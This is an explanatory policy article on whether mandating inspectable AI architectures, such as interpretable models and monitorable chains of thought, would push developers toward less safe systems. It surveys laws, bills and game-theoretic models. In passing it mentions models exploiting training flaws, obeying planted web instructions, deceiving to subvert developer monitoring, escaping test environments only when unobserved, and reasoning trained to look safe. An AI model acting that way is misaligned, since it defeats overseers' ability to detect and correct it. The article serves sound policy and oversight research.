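# Would requiring inspectable AI architectures push developers toward less safe systems?

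## What inspectable AI is and how a rule could require it

Inspectable AI is AI whose workings people can follow, so they can check how a system reached an output as well as whether the output was right. Developers do not write the rules that a large modern model applies. Instead, a training process adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and even the people who ran the training cannot tell from those numbers why the model turned down a loan or deleted a file. Some researchers and lawmakers want rules that favour or require inspectable designs. Critics answer that such rules could leave the public less protected because developers might move their most capable work outside the rules' scope, meet the wording of the rules without making their systems easier to follow, or have to use weaker models.

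Both camps use "inspectable" for several quite different things, and much of the argument depends on which of them a rule would demand.

### Three kinds of inspectability

In a hypothetical case, a bank must decide whether to lend to an applicant who has a clean payment record, heavy debts and an account she opened last year.

The bank might use a scorecard. It gives 30 points for two years without a missed payment, 20 if debts take up less than a third of income and 10 for an account older than five years, and the bank lends at 40 or above. She scores 30, so the bank refuses. Anyone can add up the points to see why, and can see that with smaller debts she would have scored 50 and got the loan. A scorecard is an *inherently interpretable model*, meaning one simple or structured enough for people to read directly. Additive models, which use a separate curve for each input and add up the results,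 are another example.

Now suppose the bank uses a neural network with several hundred inputs, and the network also rejects her application. Nobody can read the reasons from its structure, but the bank can run a second program that makes small changes to her application and lists the inputs that moved the network's score most. That list is a *post-hoc explanation*, a simplified account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. It can be accurate and still mislead. Say the network has in effect learned to reject people who have both heavy debts and a new account. Changing either one would get her approved, so the list gives both as reasons. A loan officer might conclude from the list that the network penalises heavy debts on their own, but it would approve an applicant who owes just as much and has banked there for twenty years.

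The bank could also give the file to a *reasoning model*, a language model that writes out step-by-step text, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers. Here it might note that debts take 45 per cent of her income, compare that with the bank's limit of a third, weigh the clean record and recommend refusal. An auditor can check each step, as can a second AI system that monitors the text as it is written, and either can flag the text if it dwells on the applicant's surname. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from the large AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, reports that models which exploit flaws in their training or obey instructions planted on a website often write that they are doing so, in phrases such as "Let's hack". It also cautions that the text is an incomplete record of what the model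 computed. A model's *monitorability* is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, actions or internals.

An *inspectable architecture* is a design that lets people follow how the system reached an output, either from its structure, as with the scorecard, or from reasoning the system must write out. A post-hoc explanation does not make an architecture inspectable, because the underlying network stays as opaque as before.

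### Why a transformer writes its long reasoning down

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a reasoning model's tendency to write out its steps and its need to do so to finish a task. The difference matters for regulation because the tendency can fade with the next round of training, whereas the need comes from the architecture.

Nearly all frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, use the transformer architecture. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does a small amount of computation on the output of the layer below, and it can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. Only the token the model has just written returns from the top of the stack to the bottom, where it becomes input for the next pass.

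If each layer counts as one step of reasoning, which is a simplification, a model with *L* layers can take at most *L* steps in a row before it writes anything, and about *L × T* over *T* tokens. A 100-layer model therefore can't solve a problem in one pass if the problem takes 1,000 steps that each need the result of the one before. It needs about ten passes, and the only way to carry a result from layer 100 back to layer 1 is to write something down. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on hard enough tasks, the chain of thought has to serve as the model's working memory. People can usually read it because the model first learned language from human text.

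A model with *recurrent depth* runs the same layers repeatedly before it writes each token. If it runs its 100 layers ten times, it has 1,000 steps available in one pass and can solve the problem without writing an intermediate word. Other experimental designs do something similar by feeding the model's internal numbers straight back in as its next input, instead of a written token. Both are forms of *latent reasoning*, informally called neuralese, which is multi-step reasoning that happens in a model's internal numbers and never appears as text. Researchers use the term *opaque serial depth* for the amount of step-by-step computation a model can do without passing through readable text. A model with a lot of opaque serial depth may still write useful notes, but it no longer has to, and Korbak and colleagues warn that such models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts".

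Even an ordinary transformer offers only a limited guarantee that its reasoning can be inspected. It can do short tasks in a single pass, without writing out its reasoning, and some harmful acts may be short. A long chain of thought can leave out the harmful part of the reasoning. The architecture also doesn't force words to keep their usual meanings, and training that rewards only correct answers can pull the text away from legible English. A rule that kept developers on today's transformers would therefore preserve the need to write something, but wouldn't ensure that people could understand it.

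Keeping a system inspectable may also require a developer to give up performance or money. This loss is the *inspectability cost*, which people often call the monitorability tax when discussing written reasoning. A bank that keeps its scorecard even though the network would predict defaults better makes more bad loans. An AI company that turns down recurrent depth gives up whatever speed or ability the design would have brought.

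### Five forms of rule

A government that wants inspectable systems has at least five instruments, and they take hold at different points.

An *architecture rule* governs how developers build a model. It can require certain designs, for example by allowing courts to use only scorecards or additive models in parole decisions, or ban others, for example frontier models whose opaque serial depth exceeds a set limit. An inspector checks the design itself, so a model that breaks the rule fails even if it has performed well in use.

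A *duty to explain decisions* applies to each individual decision. A bank must give a refused applicant its reasons, but it can use any model as long as it can provide those reasons. A post-hoc explanation may be enough, depending on how strictly courts and regulators interpret the duty.

An *outcome test* requires a system to meet a measured standard, whatever its design. The standard could concern performance, such as a diagnostic model finding 95 of every 100 tumours, or it could concern inspectability. Korbak and colleagues suggest measuring how much misbehaviour a monitor catches when it reads an AI agent's chain of thought in a mock environment, and a regulator could set a pass mark for a test like that. If only one kind of design could reach the mark, the test would in effect be an architecture rule.

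A *disclosure duty* requires the developer to publish certain facts or file them with an authority, but leaves it free to decide what to build. Korbak and colleagues recommend a voluntary version, in which developers would measure monitorability, publish the results in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model's release) and record there any decision to deploy a model whose architecture lacks a monitorable chain of thought. They make no recommendation on whether to show users the chain of thought itself. Showing it would let users report problems, but would also put developers under pressure to train the text to look safe, which would make it less informative to a monitor.

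Finally, a government can adopt a *procurement preference*, under which public buyers such as ministries and hospitals give inspectable products extra credit or refuse to buy any others. Only companies that want these contracts have to comply, so the effect depends on how much of the market the public sector makes up.

### Less safe than what

Whether any of these instruments would push developers towards less safe systems depends on what the systems are compared with. For policy, the relevant comparison is with the systems firms would have used without the rule for the same loans, diagnoses or programming jobs. An inspectable system with obvious faults may still be better than the one it replaced.

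A hospital might use an opaque triage model that misses 20 of every 1,000 emergencies and gives the staff no way to spot the misses. A rule could make the hospital switch to a readable model that misses 25. If the staff can see where the readable model's reasoning went wrong and catch 10 of those misses, 15 emergencies go undetected instead of 20, and the rule has made the hospital safer. If they catch only 2, the number rises to 23 and the rule has made the hospital less safe. The rule's effect on safety therefore depends on both how many errors the readable model makes and how many of them the staff catch.

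The count also has to include work that leaves the hospital's system. If doctors respond by pasting patient notes into an ordinary chatbot, the rule has caused *displacement*, the movement of work to firms, uses, places or stages of development that the rule does not cover. If the hospital buys a product with an "explanation" screen that nobody can understand, it has achieved *formal compliance*, which means meeting the wording of the rule without delivering the understanding lawmakers wanted. The count is much harder to make for frontier models, because the worst harms are rare or have not happened yet.

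### What the law requires in December 2026

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have so far mainly required explanation and disclosure, but some bills now include stricter outcome tests.

The European Union's AI Act comes nearest to a general rule about design. Article 13 covers high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers or sort job applicants. Once that part of the Act applies, providers will have to design these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. This standard depends on what the user can do with the output and does not specify a type of model. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's part in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that made the decision, such as a bank, must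 provide the explanation, not the firm that built the model. As worded, both articles would let the bank keep using a neural network if it could explain the results well enough.

Other articles govern general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from their providers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). In practice, the office enforces these articles through a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories are presumed to comply. On inspectability, the code requires disclosure, which signatories make in a model report to the AI Office. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, observes that this turns the monitorability reporting proposed by Korbak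 and colleagues into an official filing.

Martino Lena objects that the code names the stages of development at which providers must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so a provider can comply with a filing that contains little information. A loss of monitorability also does not by itself keep a model off the market. OpenAI deployed GPT-6 Astra while reporting that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which set off a public dispute.

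California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is likewise a disclosure law and prescribes no architecture. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares state and international frameworks. Nearly all of them also require security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and many require incident reports. Under such rules, a regulator learns more about the developer's conduct than about the model's reasoning.

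Three federal proposals would go further. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models and a power to block dangerous ones.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) came first, in July 2026. Its July text lists what a large developer's safety framework must cover, from risk thresholds to cybersecurity, and what its report on each new model must contain, from supported languages to the results of risk assessments. Neither list includes architecture, interpretability or chains of thought. The bill instead provides for inspection by an outside auditor, who gets access to records, staff and systems. The very largest developers must also retain a licensed body to judge whether their safeguards keep a model's expected benefits above its catastrophic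 risk. This is a loose outcome test, since the bill sets no score to reach. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

One provision of the July text does depend on monitorability, though it doesn't use the term. It gives a developer 72 hours to report that a model has used deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer that cannot follow its model's reasoning will discover, and therefore report, fewer of these episodes. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, makes a similar point about models that break out of test environments: reports fall whether a developer trains a model not to try or the model learns to try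 only when nobody is watching. The commentary adds that the July text would have overridden certain state laws but left states free to set terms for the AI they buy, which leaves room for a procurement preference. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, from early December, would create a full licensing regime that requires approval before any advanced model is released. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law; a White House body called the SI Force has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

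The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with sponsors from both parties. In their announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promise safety frameworks, incident reporting, more transparency and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues judge the bill the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use, and require models to meet government safety standards. It would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months.

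Neither the sponsors' announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a duty to use or avoid a particular architecture, but an agency could still impose one. If CAISI decided that people cannot meaningfully oversee a model that reasons in internal numbers, it might try to cap latent reasoning in its standards, and a licensing authority under the MONITOR Act might reject such models case by case. Any US architecture rule for frontier models seems more likely to come from a regulator's standard or a licence condition than from the text of a statute.

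## The case that mandates backfire

Critics of inspectability rules mostly agree that understanding an AI system is useful, but they object to what firms would do if the law required it. *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* (New and Castro, 2018) makes the broadest version of this case. It was published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, four days before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. At the time, some critics expected the GDPR to outlaw deep learning. New and Castro regard explanation as a means of preventing harm, so a rule that increases both explanation and harm defeats its purpose.

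### Weaker models

New and Castro argue that as algorithms become more accurate, they usually become more complex and therefore harder to explain. They call a duty to explain "essentially a mandate to use less-effective AI". A readable vision system for a self-driving car might be slightly worse at telling a pedestrian from a picture of one on a billboard, and that difference could kill someone. If no readable system can drive well enough, the duty would effectively ban the technology that works.

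The argument needs three premises:

1. The readable model makes more mistakes than the opaque model the firm would otherwise have used.
2. The firm cannot satisfy the rule and keep the opaque model.
3. The people who inspect the readable model don't catch enough of its mistakes to close the gap.

All three are empirical, and critics have focused on the loss of accuracy. The Center for Data Innovation (2023) returned to the subject and argued that audit tools must balance accuracy against explainability, citing work by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess on lending algorithms.

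The policy writer Dean Ball offers a theoretical reason to expect such a loss, in an essay on black boxes for his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. He describes neural networks as emergent orders, organised systems that nobody designed, like markets or brains. Training searches a vast range of possible settings for whatever works, whether or not people can follow the result. Ball also borrows the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that nobody can predict the behaviour of some systems with less work than it takes to run them. Wolfram thinks that if developers restricted training to understandable solutions, they would lose computations of this kind, and probably the successes of modern machine learning too. If he is right, Ball writes, a network's power trades off against how well people can interpret it.

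Ball only suspects this. He concedes that researchers have found tens of millions of recognisable concepts inside language models, which is more progress than he expected, and he thinks engineers may make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable". He concludes only that "regulations that expect perfect explainability from neural networks are unlikely to age well". None of the laws and bills in the previous section requires perfect explainability. A rule requiring enough insight to catch serious faults could work even if Wolfram is right.

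Requiring inspectable models may not reduce accuracy for many of the decisions that worry lawmakers most. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. When the data come as meaningful columns, such as income and payment history, simple models often predict about as well as neural networks. Her argument is strong for credit and parole decisions but much weaker for driving or programming, where the system has to work from images or text.

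### Displacement

Displacement makes the public less safe if firms find it cheaper to move the work than to comply, and if the work is more dangerous where it ends up. Whether each condition holds is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between industries.

Safety work can also move from one company to another while the product stays where it is. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game. A generalist company builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use such as lending. Either can make the product safer at a cost, a safer product earns more, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for one or both companies.

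A simple example shows how a minimum can lower safety. Suppose each company earns 10 for every point of safety in the finished product and pays the square of the number of points it adds. Without a rule, each company adds 5 points, because a sixth would cost 11 and earn only 10. The product reaches 10 points. The generalist earns 100, spends 25 and keeps 75.

Now the regulator requires only the specialist to deliver at least 8 points. If the generalist adds nothing, the specialist must supply all 8. It spends 64 and earns 80, so it stays in business. The generalist also earns 80 but spends nothing, so it keeps more than the 75 it kept before. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product falls from 10 points to 8.

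This result holds in the model as long as the generalist was investing in safety before the rule and the specialist can still make a profit under it. Whether real developers invest in safety because safer products earn more is an empirical question. Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single number and don't model explanations, but a duty to explain decisions could create the same incentive. If banks have to produce the explanations, the company that built the AI system has less reason to make it easy to explain.

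In the model, the product returns to 10 if the regulator also requires 5 points from the generalist. In a numerical example by Laufer and colleagues with three specialists, a minimum for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three uses, and adding a minimum for the generalist removed the effect. This is an argument for regulating both stages, as the EU's AI Act does by covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, though regulating both doesn't help with a developer that can move abroad.

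### Back to human judgement

A firm can also avoid a rule about algorithms by having people make the decisions. New and Castro object that the GDPR requires explanations only for algorithmic decisions, which lets companies "use humans instead of algorithms to skirt the law". A bank that finds its neural network too hard to explain could have a loan officer decide instead, even though nobody can inspect how the officer's brain reaches a decision.

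Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque AI hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. People can give reasons for a decision, but they often make them up afterwards without realising it. A loan officer, for example, may have decided in the first few seconds because the applicant was well dressed. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says that people, like neural networks, recognise handwritten numbers without being able to explain how. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues, who think people object more to opaque algorithms than to human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

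The double standard can affect policy. In 2018 a House of Lords committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine and finance, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". Zerilli and colleagues object that such requirements could keep deep learning out of the fields that could benefit most from it.

Even if human decisions are opaque too, replacing a model with people does harm only if they make worse decisions than the model. New and Castro point to taxi drivers who refuse to stop for passengers because of their race, and to employers who turn down qualified applicants with African-American-sounding names. These cases show that people are biased, but whether a given model is less biased would have to be measured for each use.

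In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill accepts that an AI system may be as transparent as a person but argues that it should still be held to a higher standard. Hill argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, are much the same in everyone and lead to mistakes that other people have learned to expect. AI systems differ from one another in data and goals, and they change quickly. A prejudiced loan officer discriminates in predictable ways, whereas a model may discriminate, and conceal it, in new ways. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in certain situations.

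A more practical remedy is for lawmakers to attach the duty to explain to the decision, whoever or whatever makes it, so that a bank couldn't avoid the duty by replacing an algorithm with a loan officer. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, recommends this for public agencies. An agency would explain an AI-supported decision in ordinary language, to the standard that already applies to its staff, and would remain fully responsible for it. New and Castro themselves write that if a decision warrants an explanation, it shouldn't matter whether an algorithm was involved.

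An architecture rule can't be neutral between people and AI in this way, because no human decision-maker could meet it. The substitution argument therefore still counts against such rules, at least where people do the job worse than an opaque model would.

### Formal compliance

Ball opens his essay with a warning from the ancient Chinese philosopher Laozi that people become "devious and inscrutable" when governments scrutinise them meticulously. Applied to AI, the argument rests on two empirical premises, that firms can produce an acceptable explanation more cheaply than they can make a system understandable, and that the people who receive the explanation can't tell the difference. If both are true, the public may come to trust systems that nobody understands any better than before.

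The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, whom Deeks (2019) quotes in the *Columbia Law Review*, doubt that individuals can use the explanations they are likely to get. New and Castro doubt that experts would do much better. After Reddit disclosed part of its post-ranking algorithm, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what that part did. Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained a system called Deep Patient on the records of 700,000 patients. It predicted disease substantially better than other methods, but its developers couldn't explain how. New and Castro also cite a warning from the UK's Government Office for Science that published code may not be the code used to make a particular decision.

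Curt Levey of the Committee for Justice and Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, another think tank, similarly concluded in the *Wall Street Journal* that transparency rules were unlikely to achieve what their supporters wanted. These cases are mainly evidence against rules that make firms disclose code or weights, and are weaker evidence against a scorecard. With reasoning models, the worry is again that developers will train them to write reasoning that looks safe.

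The argument that firms will comply only on paper is also hard to combine with the argument that mandates force them onto weaker models. A bank that can satisfy the rule with paperwork gets to keep its neural network. A critic can use both arguments, but not about the same system under the same rule. Firms are more likely to change models under a strict rule than under a loosely worded one, which encourages them to comply on paper.

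Deeks replies that Edwards and Veale overlook the courts as possible users of explanations. A judge can call experts and order a company to produce evidence, which a refused applicant can't do alone. Deeks also cites the lawyer Andrew Tutt, who suggested that a federal standard could nudge companies towards building explainability into their algorithms. Both arguments depend on somebody competent checking the explanations.

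### When full explanation starts a price war

A rule requiring AI explanations might do harm even if the explanations were free, truthful and had no effect on accuracy, according to Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*. They base this on a model of a duopoly, a market with two sellers, and often use lending as their example.

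The players are a policymaker, two firms and a population of customers, each of whom buys from one firm or the other. A customer's benefit from a firm's product is

*V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d*

Here *V* is what any product of this kind is worth to her, *q* is the product's quality, *θ* is how much she cares about quality, and *p* is the price. The last term is her loss from a poor explanation. The explanation level *ξ* runs from 0 for no explanation to 1 for a full one, which eliminates the loss. A lender that explained six of the eight factors behind a credit score would have a higher *ξ* than one that explained two. The distance *d* measures how badly the firm's method of explanation fits her case, and *t* is how much a bad fit bothers customers.

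After the policymaker sets *ξ*, the firms decide whether to offer explanations, then choose their quality, and then set their prices. At each stage they decide simultaneously and anticipate the later stages. Quality costs a firm *βq*². Under a mandatory rule, both firms must explain at the set level, so the first stage drops out. Under an optional rule, a firm may explain at that level or not at all. The policymaker wants to maximize total welfare, which is the firms' profits plus the customers' benefits.

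The trouble arises when customers care a lot about explanations and the two firms use different explanation methods. Each firm then appeals to the customers whose cases its method explains well, and those customers will pay extra to stay. As explanations become more complete, both firms' explanations suit everybody, so customers start to choose on price.

Solving the stages in reverse order gives a price of *t*(1 − *ξ*) under the mandatory rule. Each firm serves half the market and spends 1/(144*β*) on quality, which leaves a profit of *t*(1 − *ξ*)/2 − 1/(144*β*). Let *t* be $400 and let *β* be such that each firm spends $5 on quality, with all profits averaged over every customer in the market:

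| Required explanation | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 | $95 |
| 90% | $40 | $15 |
| 100% | $0 | −$5 |

If the requirement is 100 per cent, both firms lose money and leave, and customers get no product and no explanation. Until the firms leave, total welfare rises as explanation increases, so the best requirement in this example is just below 97.5 per cent, the level at which profits reach zero. The model therefore supports requiring less than complete explanation, but hardly supports requiring little. If both firms use the same method, the market has no stable outcome when the requirement is too high.

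An optional rule can avoid the price war. With the same numbers and the level set at 100 per cent, the higher-quality firm explains everything and its rival nothing, which keeps them different enough to coexist. The policymaker must therefore choose between partial explanations from both firms and a full explanation from one. Mohammadi and colleagues find that the mandatory rule generally makes society better off, but that it adds nothing when customers care mainly about quality, because both firms would then explain voluntarily. In a simplified version of the model with little room to vary price and quality, an unregulated market can do better than either rule.

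The price war follows from the model's equations, but it depends on assumptions about the world. Mohammadi and colleagues set the cost of implementing explanations at zero because free software exists. They follow Rudin in assuming no loss of accuracy, and they leave out customers who use explanations to game the system and rivals who use them to copy it. No new firm can enter when the two leave. Customers can also see the quality of each product before they buy, which removes much of the reason for inspecting AI. The model doesn't include hidden faults that an explanation might expose, so its result concerns prices and product choice much more than safety.

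*Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, adds accuracy to the model and judges policies by consumer surplus, the benefit customers keep after paying. Full explanation can still hurt both companies and customers. In Davis's *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, Malik says customers "might prefer that companies don't explain everything, which could lead to better products". But in this model, flexible rules on explanation do better than both full transparency and no regulation.

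## The case for binding rules on design

Supporters of architecture rules agree with critics that the explanations firms produce to satisfy a legal duty are often poor. They conclude that the law should govern the model itself, before firms have invested heavily in opaque designs. Cynthia Rudin makes this case for decisions about individuals, such as bail and parole. AI safety researchers make a related case about frontier models, for which nobody has a readable substitute. Their argument relies more on how competition affects developers.

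### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant assessed by the model cannot tell whether her case is one of them.

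An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to explain COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them and alleged that the tool depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model can use race to approximate COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS does not. Rudin thinks ProPublica's model summarised COMPAS's predictions without showing how COMPAS made them.

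Complicated models also fail in ordinary ways that people would notice in a simple model. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them at random, about 73 of every 100 questionnaires will contain at least one error. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects many don't know this.

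Three readable rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, so greater accuracy does not make up for these problems. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

An algorithm called CORELS found those rules by searching for the list with the lowest value of

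*error rate + λ × number of rules*

The number *λ* sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a shorter list. At 0.01, each extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point. Suppose three rules got 34 per cent of defendants wrong and ten rules got 30 per cent wrong. The short list would score 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the long one 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the algorithm would choose the short list even though its error rate is four points higher. Rudin's own method can therefore sacrifice accuracy to make a model easier to inspect.

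Rudin thinks, though, that comparisons on a fixed dataset overstate how much accuracy interpretable models lose. She worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City from records that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance much more by reading its models, spotting errors in the data and starting again, and its most accurate models were simple ones. Opaque models can hide the same kind of error in medicine. One neural network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of machine and was not medical information about the patient.

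Most of this evidence comes from fields where Rudin has worked, and she says only that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a fully opaque model. A home-equity credit challenge, described in the section on credit scoring, tested the claim more publicly. COMPAS is also an awkward example for an architecture rule because, as Rudin notes, experts designed it by hand and people could probably read it if its owner published the formula. A disclosure duty might therefore be enough.

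Why would a firm sell an opaque tool if three rules do the job? Rudin's answer is that nobody can charge much for three rules. A secret formula earns licence fees, while the prisoner who serves extra years because of a typing error bears the cost of the mistake. She sees no way around this obstacle except policy, and proposes two possible mandates for certain high-stakes decisions:

1. Nobody may deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well.
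2. A weaker version lets organisations introduce opaque models but makes them report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The first mandate largely escapes New and Castro's objection that explanation duties force firms onto weaker models, because it applies only where an interpretable model is just as good. But lawmakers must decide who has to look for that model. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and several colleagues propose that the organisation deploying an opaque model should have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. They expect that organisations would then rarely, if ever, use opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Taken literally, this standard is almost impossible to meet, because someone might always find a better interpretable model later. A workable rule would have to accept a serious, documented search. Rudin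 herself warns that a mandate applied too broadly could keep companies out of useful work.

### Why developers might abandon readable reasoning

A list of rules can't write software or run a laboratory, so Rudin's mandate is of little use at the frontier. Developers can still choose whether a model has to write out its long reasoning. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Araujo described that choice as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept monitorable architectures, but each may drop them for fear that a rival will do so first and offer the same performance more cheaply.

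A small game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Developers A and B each earn 10 while both keep readable reasoning. If only one switches to latent reasoning, it takes 4 in sales from the other. Each switch also costs both developers 3, because an accident that nobody could foresee or investigate would damage trust in the whole industry.

| | B keeps readable reasoning | B switches |
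|---|---|---|
| **A keeps readable reasoning** | A 10, B 10 | A 3, B 11 |
| **A switches** | A 11, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

If B keeps readable reasoning, A earns 11 by switching and 10 by staying. If B switches, A earns 4 by switching and 3 by staying. Switching is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both switch and earn 4 instead of the 10 each would have earned if both had stayed. A promise to stay doesn't change these numbers, so each company would still gain 1 by breaking it.

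Now a government fines any developer that switches 6, and inspectors catch half of those that do. The expected fine is 3.

| | B keeps readable reasoning | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps readable reasoning** | A 10, B 10 | A 3, B 8 |
| **A switches** | A 8, B 3 | A 1, B 1 |

Each company now does better by keeping readable reasoning, whatever the other does, so both keep it and earn 10. Neither company ends up paying the fine, but the threat has to be believable. If inspectors caught fewer than one switch in six, the expected fine would fall below 1 and companies would again gain by switching. Delaney and colleagues therefore sketch ways to verify compliance, and want governments to build the means to do so before they need them.

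The result also depends on the monitorability tax, which in this example is the 4 in sales that a developer loses if it stays readable while the other switches. If the tax were 2, switching would cost a company more than it gained, so neither would need a rule. If it were 20, the expected fine would have to exceed 17. Delaney and colleagues likewise say that the choice between voluntary agreements, domestic policy and an international agreement depends on how large the tax is compared with the benefit to society. A domestic rule that bound A but not a foreign B would leave A with 3 and B with 11.

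The game leaves out the possibility that latent reasoning would make both companies' products better or cheaper, as well as moving sales between them. If that improvement were worth more than 6 to each company, both would prefer everyone to switch. They would then have no shared interest in a rule, though the public might still need one.

Nobody knows how much more efficient latent reasoning will be than visible chains of thought. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of the report's co-authors describes an informal poll of technical AI safety people. The median respondent expected latent reasoning to be about ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches general human ability, but the answers varied enormously. The co-author doubts that developers could keep an agreement to avoid it if the advantage were more than about threefold. If both guesses are right, developers would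 be giving up too much efficiency for an agreement to hold at the time when monitoring mattered most.

### What the industry has agreed to

The large developers already share a position on architecture, but it is weak. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published a brief called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It recommended that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, but only "all else equal" and "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". The brief lists harm to monitoring as a significant drawback of latent reasoning, and says a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. It adds that other considerations may override the advice.

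In the game above, the developer that switches gains 4 in sales, so all else is not equal. A preference that holds only when all else is equal stops applying as soon as competition starts to matter.

About seven months later, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of its new model, Astra (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the computation in Astra was no more than about twice as deep as in GPT-4, and that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". Constantin points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to weigh monitorability before training or deploying a model.

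The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions in *Astra is hard to monitor*, believes that OpenAI is holding back but doubts that this can last, because every developer will be tempted to add more recurrence if it works better. Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, said he would love the leading companies to commit never to train a recurrent model at frontier scale. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted them to collectively rule out the most dangerous forms of training. Support for coordination therefore extends inside OpenAI, whose choice set off the dispute, though Korbak was asking for a commitment between companies, not a law.

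### Deciding before the training run

A government or a group of companies could try to protect monitorability without mentioning architecture. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has proposed that companies use a model internally only if, in tests, it fails to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. Supporters of an architecture commitment replied that such tests happen too late and detect too little.

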